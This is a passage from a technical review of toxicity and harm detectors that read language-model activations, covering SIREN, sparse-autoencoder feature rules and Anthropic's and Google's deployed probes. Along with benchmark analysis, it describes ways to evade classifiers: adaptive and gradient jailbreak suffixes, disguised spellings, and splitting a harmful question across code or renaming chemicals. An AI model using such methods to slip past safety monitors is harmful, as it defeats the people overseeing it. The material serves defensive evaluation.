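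Choosing a head separately for each group makes the problem worse, because the best result for a small group will tend to be too high. In the first version of the study, Furniturewala and Zubiaga silenced the most vulnerable head for each group, which recovered 51.35% for ToxiGen statements about women and 29.83% for those about Muslims. Suppose a group has five altered texts, and silencing any head has a 10% chance of correcting each one by luck. A given head would correct three or more of them less than 1% of the time, but if the 144 heads acted independently, the best of them would do so about 71% of the time. Real heads are not independent, so the exact figure would differ.

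The same caution applies to heads that seem to matter for only one group. The first version reported one such head for Jigsaw comments that mention bisexual people. With 144 heads and 20 groups, there are 2,880 combinations, and some will stand out by chance. Testing the chosen head on new texts about the same group would help show whether its effect is real.

Even in large samples, the differences between groups could arise because some groups have a larger share of toxic comments. On Jigsaw, silencing two heads in BERT corrects about 74% of false alarms on harmless comments and none of the evasions by toxic ones. If those rates were the same for every group, recovery would be about 67 points for a group where 10% of the altered comments are toxic and about 30 points for one where 60% are. A fair comparison would have to report toxic and harmless comments separately for each group.

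Recovery is also a poor measure of fairness because it leaves out how many errors the attack caused. For example, an attack might cause false alarms on 60 of 100 harmless comments about one group and 10 of 100 about another. If the repair corrects 30 of the first group's false alarms and one of the second's, recovery is 50% for the first group and 10% for the second, but the first group still has more than three times as many false alarms (30 compared with nine).

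Recovery on altered texts also doesn't show how a repair affects ordinary texts. After the Jigsaw repair, BERT misses 21 more toxic comments per 100, and some of these may be insults aimed at the groups in question. A group could have a recovery of 100 points because the detector no longer flags harmless comments about it, even though the detector now misses more abuse directed at its members. To judge whether a repair is fair, a platform would need to compare each group's false-positive rate and its share of missed toxic comments before and after the change, on both altered and unaltered texts.

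## Training a guard on activations from every layer

SIREN, a classifier that Jiao and colleagues proposed in April 2026, gives a detector more information by using activations from every layer of an unmodified language model, called the backbone. Silencing attention heads, by contrast, removes information, some of which the detector needed to recognise insults on Jigsaw. SIREN covers harmful content in general, including requests for help with crimes as well as insults and threats.

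### From activations to a score

For a text of *T* tokens, layer *l* produces a list of numbers xₗ,ₜ for each token *t*. SIREN averages them over the tokens, so that every text yields one list per layer, whatever its length:

x̄ₗ = (1/T) Σₜ xₗ,ₜ.

It does this for both the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds to, and the activations of the small network that processes each token separately.

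SIREN then fits a linear probe to each layer. Over *N* training texts with labels yᵢ, it looks for the weights Wₗ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, σ(Wₗ x̄ₗ,ᵢ)) + λ‖Wₗ‖₁.

The function σ turns the probe's output into probabilities, and *L* is the cross-entropy loss. The last term is λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. This penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero, so the probe is called sparse.

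Jiao and colleagues call each number in a layer's list a neuron. To select the most useful ones, they divide each weight's absolute value by the total for the layer, rank the results, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked neurons whose shares add up to more than a threshold η. These are the layer's "safety neurons". Here is an invented layer with five neurons:

| Neuron | Weight | Share of total | Running total |
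|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| B | −0.60 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.900 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.975 |
| E | −0.05 | 0.025 | 1.000 |

With η = 0.6, neuron A alone falls short of the threshold, but A and B together reach 0.75, so SIREN keeps only those two. A threshold of 0.8 would add C. The sign of the weight doesn't matter, so B counts as a safety neuron even though a high value of B points towards "harmless". *NeST* (2026), which uses a similar probe to find safety neurons, keeps only those that point towards "harmful".

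Some layers are more informative than others. SIREN measures each probe's F1, fₗ, on texts held back from training, and gives the layer the weight

αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min).

If three layers had F1 scores of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.76, their weights would be 0, 1 and 0.67. The lowest-scoring layer always gets a weight of zero, so SIREN uses every layer except that one.

Finally, SIREN multiplies each layer's selected activations by αₗ and joins them into one long list:

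z = [α₁ x̄₁(S₁), α₂ x̄₂(S₂), …, α_L x̄_L(S_L)],

where x̄ₗ(Sₗ) contains only the safety neurons of layer *l*. A network with two or three hidden layers turns *z* into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1.

### What the selection and the layer weights add

Selecting neurons makes SIREN's classifier much smaller but hardly more accurate. On Llama 3.2 1B, a threshold of 0.6 keeps 571 of 32,706 neurons and gives an average F1 of 84.0. A threshold of 0.9 keeps 4,214 neurons and gives 85.8, while a threshold of 1.0 gives 85.7. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best threshold beats 1.0 by 0.7 points.

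Jiao and colleagues show that a small subset of neurons is enough for a probe, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that safety information is concentrated in that subset. If ten neurons carry much the same information, a sparse probe may keep one and set the weights of the other nine to zero, so an unselected neuron can still be informative. As with any probe, a large weight also doesn't show that the language model itself relies on the neuron.

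The layer weights raise average F1 by 1.3 points on both models tested, compared with treating all layers equally. About half of this gain comes from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, where F1 rises by 3.8 points on one model and 4.5 on the other. That dataset is by far the smallest, with 1,344 of the 236,528 training texts.

SIREN uses the same layer weights for every text. *PGuard* (2026), a detector from Alibaba that also uses a frozen backbone, calculates separate weights for each token from the activations, because the most useful layer may differ even between words in the same text.

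### The comparison with guard models

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are fine-tuned versions of general-purpose models. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the same models and compared each guard with its SIREN counterpart on seven benchmarks. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts.

| Backbone | Guard model | SIREN | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3Guard | 85.6 | 81.7 |
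| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama Guard 3 | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN beat Llama Guard 3 on all seven benchmarks, but Qwen3Guard beat SIREN on two of them at both model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard scored 84.9 to SIREN's 83.5 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, and 90.6 to 88.3 on WildGuard, which includes jailbreak prompts. SIREN's largest lead over Qwen3Guard-4B was on OpenAI Moderation (91.2 to 78.3). Without that benchmark, its average lead would shrink from 3.3 points to 1.7.

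A more serious problem is that SIREN was trained on the training splits of the same seven benchmarks, while the guards ran as released. The benchmarks define harm differently. A question about drug doses, for example, might be labelled unsafe in one dataset and ordinary medical information in another. SIREN could learn each dataset's standard from its labelled examples. A guard that applies one policy everywhere will lose points wherever the labels differ from that policy, even if the policy is sensible.

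The guards' errors fit this explanation. Qwen3Guard-0.6B caught 95% of the harmful texts in the SafeRLHF benchmark but only 63% in Aegis, while SIREN's precision and recall varied much less across benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues speculate that general-purpose models learn a universal concept of harm from their training data and that safety fine-tuning may distort it, but training on the benchmarks' own labels is a simpler explanation.

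A fair test would fine-tune the whole backbone on SIREN's training data and compare it with SIREN. Two of SIREN's creators, Jiao and Anderson (2026), later made this kind of comparison for a related task in *Agent Safety From Within*. They classified records of language models using tools, such as one in which a model sends a payment when the user only asked it to review an invoice. One of their detectors closely resembles SIREN because it selects the most useful activations in each layer and combines them. They report scores averaged over six benchmarks.

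| System, all based on Qwen3-4B | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| AgentDoG, a specialised guard, as released | 62.3 |
| Whole model fine-tuned on the benchmarks' training data | 84.2 |
| Classifier on activations from many layers, same training data | 86.2 |

The classifier scores 24 points higher than the released guard, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data closes 22 points of that gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fully fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the classifier (85.8 to 85.4). If the same is true on SIREN's benchmarks, most or all of its 3-point lead over Qwen3Guard could come from the training data. Reading the activations would then be a way to reach about the same accuracy as fine-tuning with less compute.

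The two methods also work together. When Jiao and Anderson trained their classifier on the activations of the fine-tuned models, it scored 2.3 points higher than the models' own outputs on Qwen and 1.2 points higher on Llama. SIREN scored 87.6 when trained on the activations of Qwen3Guard-4B, compared with 86.7 when trained on those of the unmodified Qwen3-4B.

Outside evidence is less favourable to activation-based detectors. *PGuard* reports that existing detectors that use the protected model's internals perform worse overall than the leading separate guard models. Its own detector averages an F1 of 0.836 on text prompts, which the paper describes as approaching the performance of separate guard models.

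### Why the middle layers do better than the last

On Qwen3-4B, single-layer probes peak at an F1 of about 79 in the middle of the model and do worse in the final layers. The usual explanation is that early layers mostly represent spelling and grammar, middle layers represent meaning, and the final layers prepare the next word. For example, after "tell me how to make a", the last layer must help make words such as "cake" more likely than words such as "the". That choice depends only indirectly on whether the whole request is dangerous, so information about the danger may be harder to extract there.

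*Tripwire* (2026) identified safety neurons by a different method and found the same pattern. The neurons were most common in layers 12 to 16 of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and in layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B. All three models had almost none in the early layers.

This doesn't show that guard models lose information by their last layer, because fine-tuning has taught that layer to separate "safe" from "unsafe". Jiao and Anderson therefore tested the guards themselves on pairs of records. Both records in a pair had the same messages and final action, but one had information removed from the tool's description, which made the action unsafe. The guards' outputs rated the unsafe record as less safe no more often than chance. A direction in the activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and intermediate layers gave the best results. Some guards therefore compute information that their outputs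 don't reflect, at least for this kind of harm. The outputs were much better on openly harmful content, where they ranked more than 70% of pairs correctly.

For toxicity, the benefit of using many layers is less certain. SIREN's F1 is about 8 points higher than the best single-layer probe's, but SIREN also replaces the linear probe with a larger, non-linear network. Jiao and colleagues don't report how that network performs on a single layer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a probe with 12.6 million parameters, trained on only the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, reached an F1 of 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0. SIREN scored 83.8% and 82.9% on the same benchmarks with the same Llama model. The two studies may calculate F1 differently, but the similar scores suggest that the larger classifier accounts for part of SIREN's 8-point lead.

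### Training and running costs

SIREN trains 14 million parameters on the 4-billion-parameter model, about 250 times fewer than full fine-tuning. Training takes 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor. This makes it practical to retrain the classifier when new kinds of harm appear.

The computation SIREN saves when it runs is harder to assess. Jiao and colleagues estimate that it needs about a quarter of a guard model's computation, because a guard has to generate a verdict of at least four tokens while SIREN needs a single pass. But they assume that each generated token takes one pass and that every pass takes the same computation, which leaves out most of the work of processing the input, assumed to be 128 tokens long. A guard that generates four tokens processes 131 in total (the input and the first three tokens of its verdict) and SIREN processes 128, so by this count SIREN saves only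 about 2%.

Reading a verdict from activations saves time because a guard that writes its verdict has to generate tokens one after another. Jiao and Anderson measured 40 milliseconds per verdict for their own detector on Qwen3-4B. AgentDoG took 53 milliseconds to generate two tokens, and Qwen3Guard took 215 milliseconds to generate about 13.

The saving in computation is far larger if the backbone is the chatbot itself, because the activations already exist. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) calculates that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe attached to the model generating the text. SIREN's released software, UofTCSSLab's *llm-siren*, instead runs its own copy of Qwen3-0.6B and never accesses the chatbot's activations. A platform can therefore use it with a closed commercial chatbot or to screen ordinary comments, but has to pay to run a second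 model, as with any guard.

### Unfamiliar text and unfinished responses

Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN on data unlike its training texts using Think, a benchmark of reasoning traces, which are the working that some language models write out before they answer. Qwen3Guard's developers created Think by giving harmful prompts to three reasoning models and having people label the results. SIREN outscored the guards on all three models' traces, by an average of 11.2 points for the largest backbone. These scores are better evidence than those on the seven main benchmarks because SIREN was not trained on any of Think's labels.

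Other activation-based detectors have lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. When Jiao and Anderson held each of their six benchmarks out of training in turn, their multi-layer classifier's score on Qwen3-4B fell from 86.2 to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG. The SIREN paper does not repeat its main comparison in this way, so it is unclear how well SIREN would do on a dataset such as Aegis without training on it.

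SIREN can also check a response while a chatbot is still writing it, as probes in some commercial systems do. It averages the activations of the tokens written so far and applies the same classifier, with no further training. In Think, annotators marked the stretch where each trace becomes harmful. SIREN had flagged more of the harmful traces than Qwen3Guard's streaming version by the end of that stretch, and the same was true at each check up to 256 tokens later.

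This test measured only recall on harmful traces. A detector that flagged everything from the first word would get a perfect score, so a separate test would be needed to show a low rate of false alarms. *When Do Model Internals Help?* reports both recall and false alarms for other detectors. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 94.8% of harmful responses during generation, but it also flagged 5.8% of safe ones. A probe that updates its score as the text grows flagged only 1.7% of safe responses.

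Averaging could also delay detection in long responses. If a chatbot writes 500 harmless tokens and then 20 harmful ones, the harmful ones make up less than 4% of the average. *NeST* avoids averaging over all tokens for this reason. SIREN's results on Think suggest that the problem is manageable for reasoning traces, but someone could add harmless text to hide a harmful passage.

### Typing errors and deliberate attacks

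A detector can do well on unfamiliar text and still be easy to fool, because an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that works. Think's traces are unlike SIREN's training data, but nobody chose their wording to evade a detector.

SIREN's paper, including its appendix, reports no test on deliberately altered text. WildGuard's jailbreak prompts come closest, but they were written to get past chatbots, and SIREN was trained on similar prompts. WildGuard is also one of the two benchmarks on which Qwen3Guard outperformed SIREN. Later studies of related detectors have mostly examined other questions. *Safety Beyond the Interface* leaves resistance to attacks for future work, and *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which cites SIREN, audits what such detectors respond to.

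The most relevant evidence comes from *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise malicious prompts, then added typing errors to the test prompts. In one condition, each prompt had about three small errors, such as a neighbouring key or a wrong punctuation mark, mostly near the end. In the other, every second word contained a typo. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of malicious prompts each probe caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

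| Where the probe takes its activations | About three errors | Every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged | 0.3 | 16.8 |

A typo strongly changes the activations of the mistyped word, but the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. A few errors therefore barely change an average over the whole prompt, though they can cause serious errors in a probe that uses only the last token. When half the words contain errors, much of the average shifts. SIREN also averages over all tokens, so it may well handle occasional typos but struggle with text disguised throughout, such as "y0u st*pid 1diot". However, the probe in the last row used a single layer and transformed each token's activations before averaging them, whereas SIREN averages first and combines many layers, so its losses could be smaller or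 larger.

The same experiments show that a probe's resistance to typos has little to do with its accuracy on new data. David and colleagues found that holding out entire datasets lowered the AUROC of their probes from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos. A few typos had almost no effect on the probe that averages over all tokens, but its AUROC still fell when the dataset changed.

David and colleagues repaired the last-token probe by appending a short fixed text to the prompt and reading the activations there, a few tokens after the last error. This cut the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. Adding mistyped examples to the training data instead left a loss of 3.7. The appended text would help less if the errors were spread over the whole prompt, and they did not design it to stop an attacker who knows about it.

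Deliberate changes to a text can reduce detection much more than accidental ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had altered. All 300 scored well below the blocking threshold.

Using many layers might make SIREN harder to fool than that probe, because an altered text would have to look harmless in several layers at once. However, every layer processes the same altered words, and each depends on the one before, so a change that hides toxicity in one layer may also hide it in the next. Combining SIREN classifiers from three backbones, which raised average F1 to 87.7, might be harder to fool, but Jiao and colleagues tested the combination only for accuracy.

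Nobody appears to have published an attack on SIREN, whether with swapped words, disguised spellings or the detector's own gradients. A gradient attack would be easy to try, since anyone can download both the trained classifier and its backbone. Without such tests, there is no evidence that SIREN resists altered text better than Qwen3Guard or a BERT detector.

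## Toxicity classifiers built from sparse features

SIREN's score comes from a network that combines hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a moderator can't easily find out why it flagged a comment. Inspecting a single neuron rarely helps, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders rewrite these neurons' activations as a short list of features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing, such as insults or French text.

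### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, without changing the model itself. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, give its two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

e(x) = σ(Wₑ x + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d e(x) + b_d.

Here *x* is one token's activation at a given layer. The encoder turns it into a much longer list e(x), which contains the strength of every feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

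‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖e(x)‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how strongly training favours short lists.

For example, an activation of just two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), might be rebuilt from a dictionary of three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can rebuild it exactly on its own with a strength of 2, so it incurs a smaller penalty. If many texts have activations in that direction, training will tend to give them a feature of their own.

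Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the *k* strongest features for each token. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released such autoencoders for every layer of seven models. For Qwen3-8B, they turn 4,096 numbers into about 65,000 features, with at most 50 or 100 active per token.

The autoencoder is trained without labels, so training doesn't identify which features correspond to toxicity. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

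### Choosing features by how often they fire

The Qwen Team built a toxicity classifier from these features without further training. They used a multilingual toxicity dataset with about 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic. For each language, they used 4,000 examples to find features and 1,000 to test them.

A feature fires on a text if its strength is above zero for at least one token. For each feature *f*, the team calculated the gap

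Δ_f = P(f fires | toxic) − P(f fires | clean)

and kept the one, two, five or ten features with the largest gaps in a layer. The rule flags a new text if any of these features fires. It doesn't weight the features, and nobody has to know beforehand what they mean.

Here are four invented features:

| Feature | Fires on toxic texts | Fires on clean texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4% | 76 points |
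| B | 45% | 3% | 42 points |
| C | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| D | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

With A and B, the rule misses a toxic text only if neither feature fires. If the features fire independently within each class, the probability of this is 0.20 × 0.55, or 11%, so the rule catches 89% of toxic texts. It wrongly flags 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or 7%, of clean texts. The next table gives the results for longer lists on a test set that is half toxic.

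| Features used | Toxic texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4% | 0.87 |
| A, B | 89% | 7% | 0.91 |
| A, B, C | 92% | 9% | 0.92 |
| A, B, C, D | 99.6% | 73% | 0.73 |

Each additional feature can only add flags, so both columns rise. Feature D ruins the classifier even though it fires more often on toxic texts than on clean ones.

Among 1,000 comments with Jigsaw's natural share of toxic comments, the rule with A and B would flag 70 of the 79 toxic ones and 63 harmless ones. Its F1 would be 0.66 instead of 0.91.

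A long text gives a feature more chances to fire by mistake. If a feature fires on one in 1,000 harmless tokens, it flags 2% of harmless comments with 20 tokens and 39% of harmless articles with 500. But harmless padding can't dilute the signal, whereas it could dilute SIREN's averages. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so a feature that fires on an insult still fires there when text is added after it, though text added before the insult could change its activations.

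### Results in English and other languages

On English, the best version of the rule had an F1 above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The most useful layers were in the middle and later parts of the models, and listing more than a few features helped little. The Qwen Team picked the best layer by its test score, so the figure is probably too high. The effect should be small, because the layer with the largest single gap in the discovery data was usually the best or close to it.

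The team also applied the features found in English to the other languages. These features worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. Features from the larger model transferred better. When the team searched for features in each language separately, European languages shared more of their top features with each other than with distant languages, mostly in the middle layers. Some features therefore seem to respond to toxicity in several languages, and others to the vocabulary of one.

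A platform doesn't have to rely on transfer if it has some labelled texts in the language. Using a tenth of the discovery data preserved about 99% of the classifier's performance, averaged over the 13 languages. Combining the best feature from each of several layers helped for languages in which no single layer had a strong feature.

*Qwen-Scope* doesn't compare the rule with a trained classifier, so its scores don't show how much accuracy the rule loses by being simple. It also doesn't test the rule on altered text.

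### Sparse features against raw activations

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing comparison in an earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used five languages from the same toxicity dataset and the autoencoders Google had released for its Gemma 2 models. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens, converted the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the results. The classifier computes a weighted sum, as an ordinary linear probe does, but its inputs are thousands of yes-or-no features.

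The classifier reached an F1 of 0.99 when trained and tested on English. The Qwen rule's score is reported only as "exceeding 0.90", so training weights on all the features may add several points, although the rule used a different model and probably a different sample. The 0.99 also suggests that the English texts are easy to classify, perhaps because many of the toxic ones contain swear words. ToxiGen would be a harder test for both methods because its statements rarely contain swear words.

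The main text of the study reports an advantage for sparse features over raw activations, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 compared with 0.80 to 0.85. The appendix gives macro F1 by layer, and there the advantage nearly disappears:

| Model | Layer | Sparse features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
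| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

These scores are lower than those in the main text, probably because they include classifiers tested on a language they were not trained on. Sparse features score higher in three of the six rows and lower in the other three. They lead by more than one point only at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model.

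Even this comparison gives sparse features an advantage, because they came from every token of the text, while the raw activations came only from the last one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) measured the effect of this difference. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the sparse probe won on 2.2% of datasets. It won on 19.6% when it alone could use all tokens, and on 8.7% when the ordinary probe could use them too.

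Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main test on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task, they selected the most accurate of five ordinary kinds of probe on validation data and scored it on new data. They then added sparse probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. A sparse probe did best on the validation data for 14 tasks, but average accuracy on new data fell slightly. Sparse probes also brought no overall gain when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, the conditions where a short list of meaningful features might have helped most.

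Sparse features probably won't bring large gains, because the encoder calculates them from the activation and can't add information. At best they make the existing information easier to use, and they usually lose some of it. In small dictionaries that Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B, 20 active features per token reproduced only about 54% of the variation in the activations.

### Features that stop firing

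A feature can have a clear meaning and still fail on text that differs only slightly from the text on which researchers found it. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' probing tasks, a single feature identified sentences that mentioned a living room with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences, and it didn't fire at all on the French phrase for "living room". The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", was correct but left out that the mentions had to be in English or something close to it.

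*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that a word change within one language can similarly replace many of a sentence's most active features while preserving its meaning, although the language models themselves were also fragile to such changes.

One cause of unreliable features is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one that should also apply. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for insults in general and another for the word "idiot". The autoencoder could activate both whenever "idiot" appears, but the sparsity penalty is lower if it activates only the specific feature and uses it to represent the insult as well. The general feature then activates on most insults but not on "idiot". A rule that relies on the general feature would miss one of the most common insults, and a reader couldn't tell this from the feature's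 label.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues try to reduce absorption by replacing 30% of the words in the autoencoder's training text with "..." before the language model processes it. This breaks up words that usually occur together, so the autoencoder is less likely to merge their features. With 20 active features per token, the score for Gemma 2 2B rose from 90.8 to 94.6, where 100 means no absorption. With 80 or 160, it was already about 99 and fell slightly.

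The team then tested probes on eight datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. Masking raised the average AUROC by 1.5% for one model and 2.4% for the other, but probes on raw activations still did better. Like random noise, random masking doesn't target the words that an attacker would change. Nobody appears to have tested whether a toxicity classifier built on such an autoencoder resists deliberate alterations.

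### Passing a model's activations through an autoencoder

An autoencoder can also filter activations inside the model. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced one layer's activations in a chat model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so later layers received only what the active features could represent. An attack that depends on details the reconstruction leaves out should fail.

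The experiments covered jailbreaks, not toxicity classifiers. The main attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request, chosen over 500 steps using the model's gradients. The table shows how often it succeeded across six models.

| Added tokens prepared against | Model attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 59.4% |
| Original model | Model with autoencoder | 17.5% |
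| Model with autoencoder | Model with autoencoder | 23.2% |

The last row shows results for an adaptive attack, which most of the toxicity studies don't include. On average, the defence kept most of its effect, but results varied widely between models. On Gemma 2 9B, old attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time and new ones 38.1%.

On Llama 3.3 70B, new attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 18.1% for old ones. An attacker who knows the defence can reuse the old tokens, so a thorough search should do at least as well. The low figure therefore suggests that the search missed attacks that exist. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, Saiyed and colleagues found stronger tokens by extending the search from 500 steps to 1,500. Tokens prepared against the version with the autoencoder then succeeded against the original 64% of the time, up from 24%. They don't report how well the longer search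 worked against the defended model.

Resistance to attacks depended on how many features the autoencoder could use and where it was placed in the model. The next table gives the success rate of old attacks on Gemma 2 9B. Without an autoencoder, the rate was 77.3%.

| Active features (layer 20) | Success rate | Layer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% | 5 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% | 10 | 3.7% |
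| 68 | 14.4% | 20 | 13.9% |
| 138 | 15.6% | 30 | 8.1% |
| 310 | 21.2% | 35 | 51.4% |

Using fewer features gave more protection. The autoencoder helped much less in the last layers, presumably because the attack has already changed what the model is about to output by then, and the reconstruction preserves that change.

The effect on normal behaviour is much less clear. Saiyed and colleagues measured it by how often the models complied with harmful requests without the attack's added tokens. With the autoencoder at its standard layer, this rate fell from 29.6% to 1.8% on Gemma 2 9B but rose from 18.8% to 26.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't measure how well the models answered ordinary questions. A model reduced to 11 features per token may write nonsense, which would also count as a failed attack.

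Given the sparsity result, a sparser dictionary might help a toxicity detector by removing more of the details that an attack exploits. But sparser dictionaries also rebuild the activations less accurately and, in Narayanaswamy and colleagues' tests, showed more absorption. Probes on sparser dictionaries were also less accurate in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison.

### Tracing a verdict to a feature

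The main advantage of the Qwen rule is that a moderator can check every flag. If the rule removes a comment, the moderator can look up which feature fired, in which layer and on which word, then read other texts where it also fires. This explanation is exact because the rule consists only of the listed features, whereas any such explanation of a guard model's verdict is a guess.

The meaning of a feature is less certain, since the descriptions come from a language model and can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. A correct label can also be too narrow. The Qwen Team looked for features that cause models to repeat themselves endlessly, and found that the same features were active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question. A feature for insults might also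 fire on a comment that quotes an insult to complain about it. Moderators would notice this sooner by reading the flagged comments than by reading the label.

They could then repair the rule by removing the feature. In the invented example, removing B lowers false alarms from 7% to 4% of clean texts, but also lowers detection from 89% to 80% of toxic ones. Both effects are easy to measure in advance. Unlike silencing an attention head, removing the feature leaves everything else working as before.

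The rule explains missed comments less well. If an insult passes, the moderator learns only that none of the listed features fired. The cause could be an altered spelling, feature absorption, or a kind of abuse that the list doesn't cover.

None of this makes the classifier hard to fool. Gallifant and colleagues say it is an open question whether sparse features in general resist attack. Anyone can download the Qwen autoencoders, and an attacker who knows or guesses which features the classifier uses has to keep at most ten features at zero to avoid detection. Causing a false alarm could be even easier, because only one of those features has to fire.

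## Activation probes beside text classifiers in deployed chatbots

Anthropic and Google both run activation probes in commercial chatbots, and both have tested them against deliberate attacks, which the developers of SIREN and the Qwen toxicity rule did not do. These probes target dangerous misuse more than toxic comments. Anthropic's screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google's for requests for help with cyberattacks, so their error rates don't predict how well a probe would catch insults. Other findings apply more readily to toxicity detection. Any probe that scores text token by token needs a rule for combining those scores into a verdict, and any probe can fail when someone changes the underlying model.

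### Judging a response together with its prompt

Anthropic's first defence of this kind used two fine-tuned language models. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the chatbot's response without access to the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across a long piece of code and ask the chatbot to put the question back together. Or the attacker could have the chatbot replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, such as food flavourings, so that the second classifier would not flag the response.

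These disguises also make the chatbot's answers worse. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Someone who disguises an insult is limited instead by whether a human reader can understand it.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt while the chatbot is still writing. The same approach applies to discussion sites, where a detector that scores each comment alone can miss an insult that depends on the post above it.

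The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two older classifiers. To reduce the cost, Anthropic first added a smaller text classifier that screened every exchange and passed about 10% to the exchange classifier. It then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

### Scoring each token

While a chatbot generates a response, it computes activations for every token anyway. The probe joins the activations from all layers at token *t* into one list ψₜ and computes

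zₜ = wᵀψₜ + b.

A higher score zₜ means the exchange looks more harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that computing the score takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A chatbot's response can contain thousands of tokens, and a single high score would be enough to block it. During training, the probe therefore averages its scores over a sliding window of *M* tokens:

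z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M.

Anthropic uses a window of 16 tokens. The following invented example has five tokens, a window of three and a threshold of 1.5. Text A contains one misleading word, and text B becomes steadily more harmful.

| Token | A: score | A: window average | B: score | B: window average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | – | −2 | – |
| 2 | −1 | – | 1 | – |
| 3 | 5 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.67 |
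| 4 | −2 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.67 | 3 | 3.33 |

Without averaging, the probe would block text A at the third token, where the score is 5. With averaging, it lets text A through and blocks text B at the fourth token.

In the running chatbot, Anthropic uses an exponential moving average instead:

eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁.

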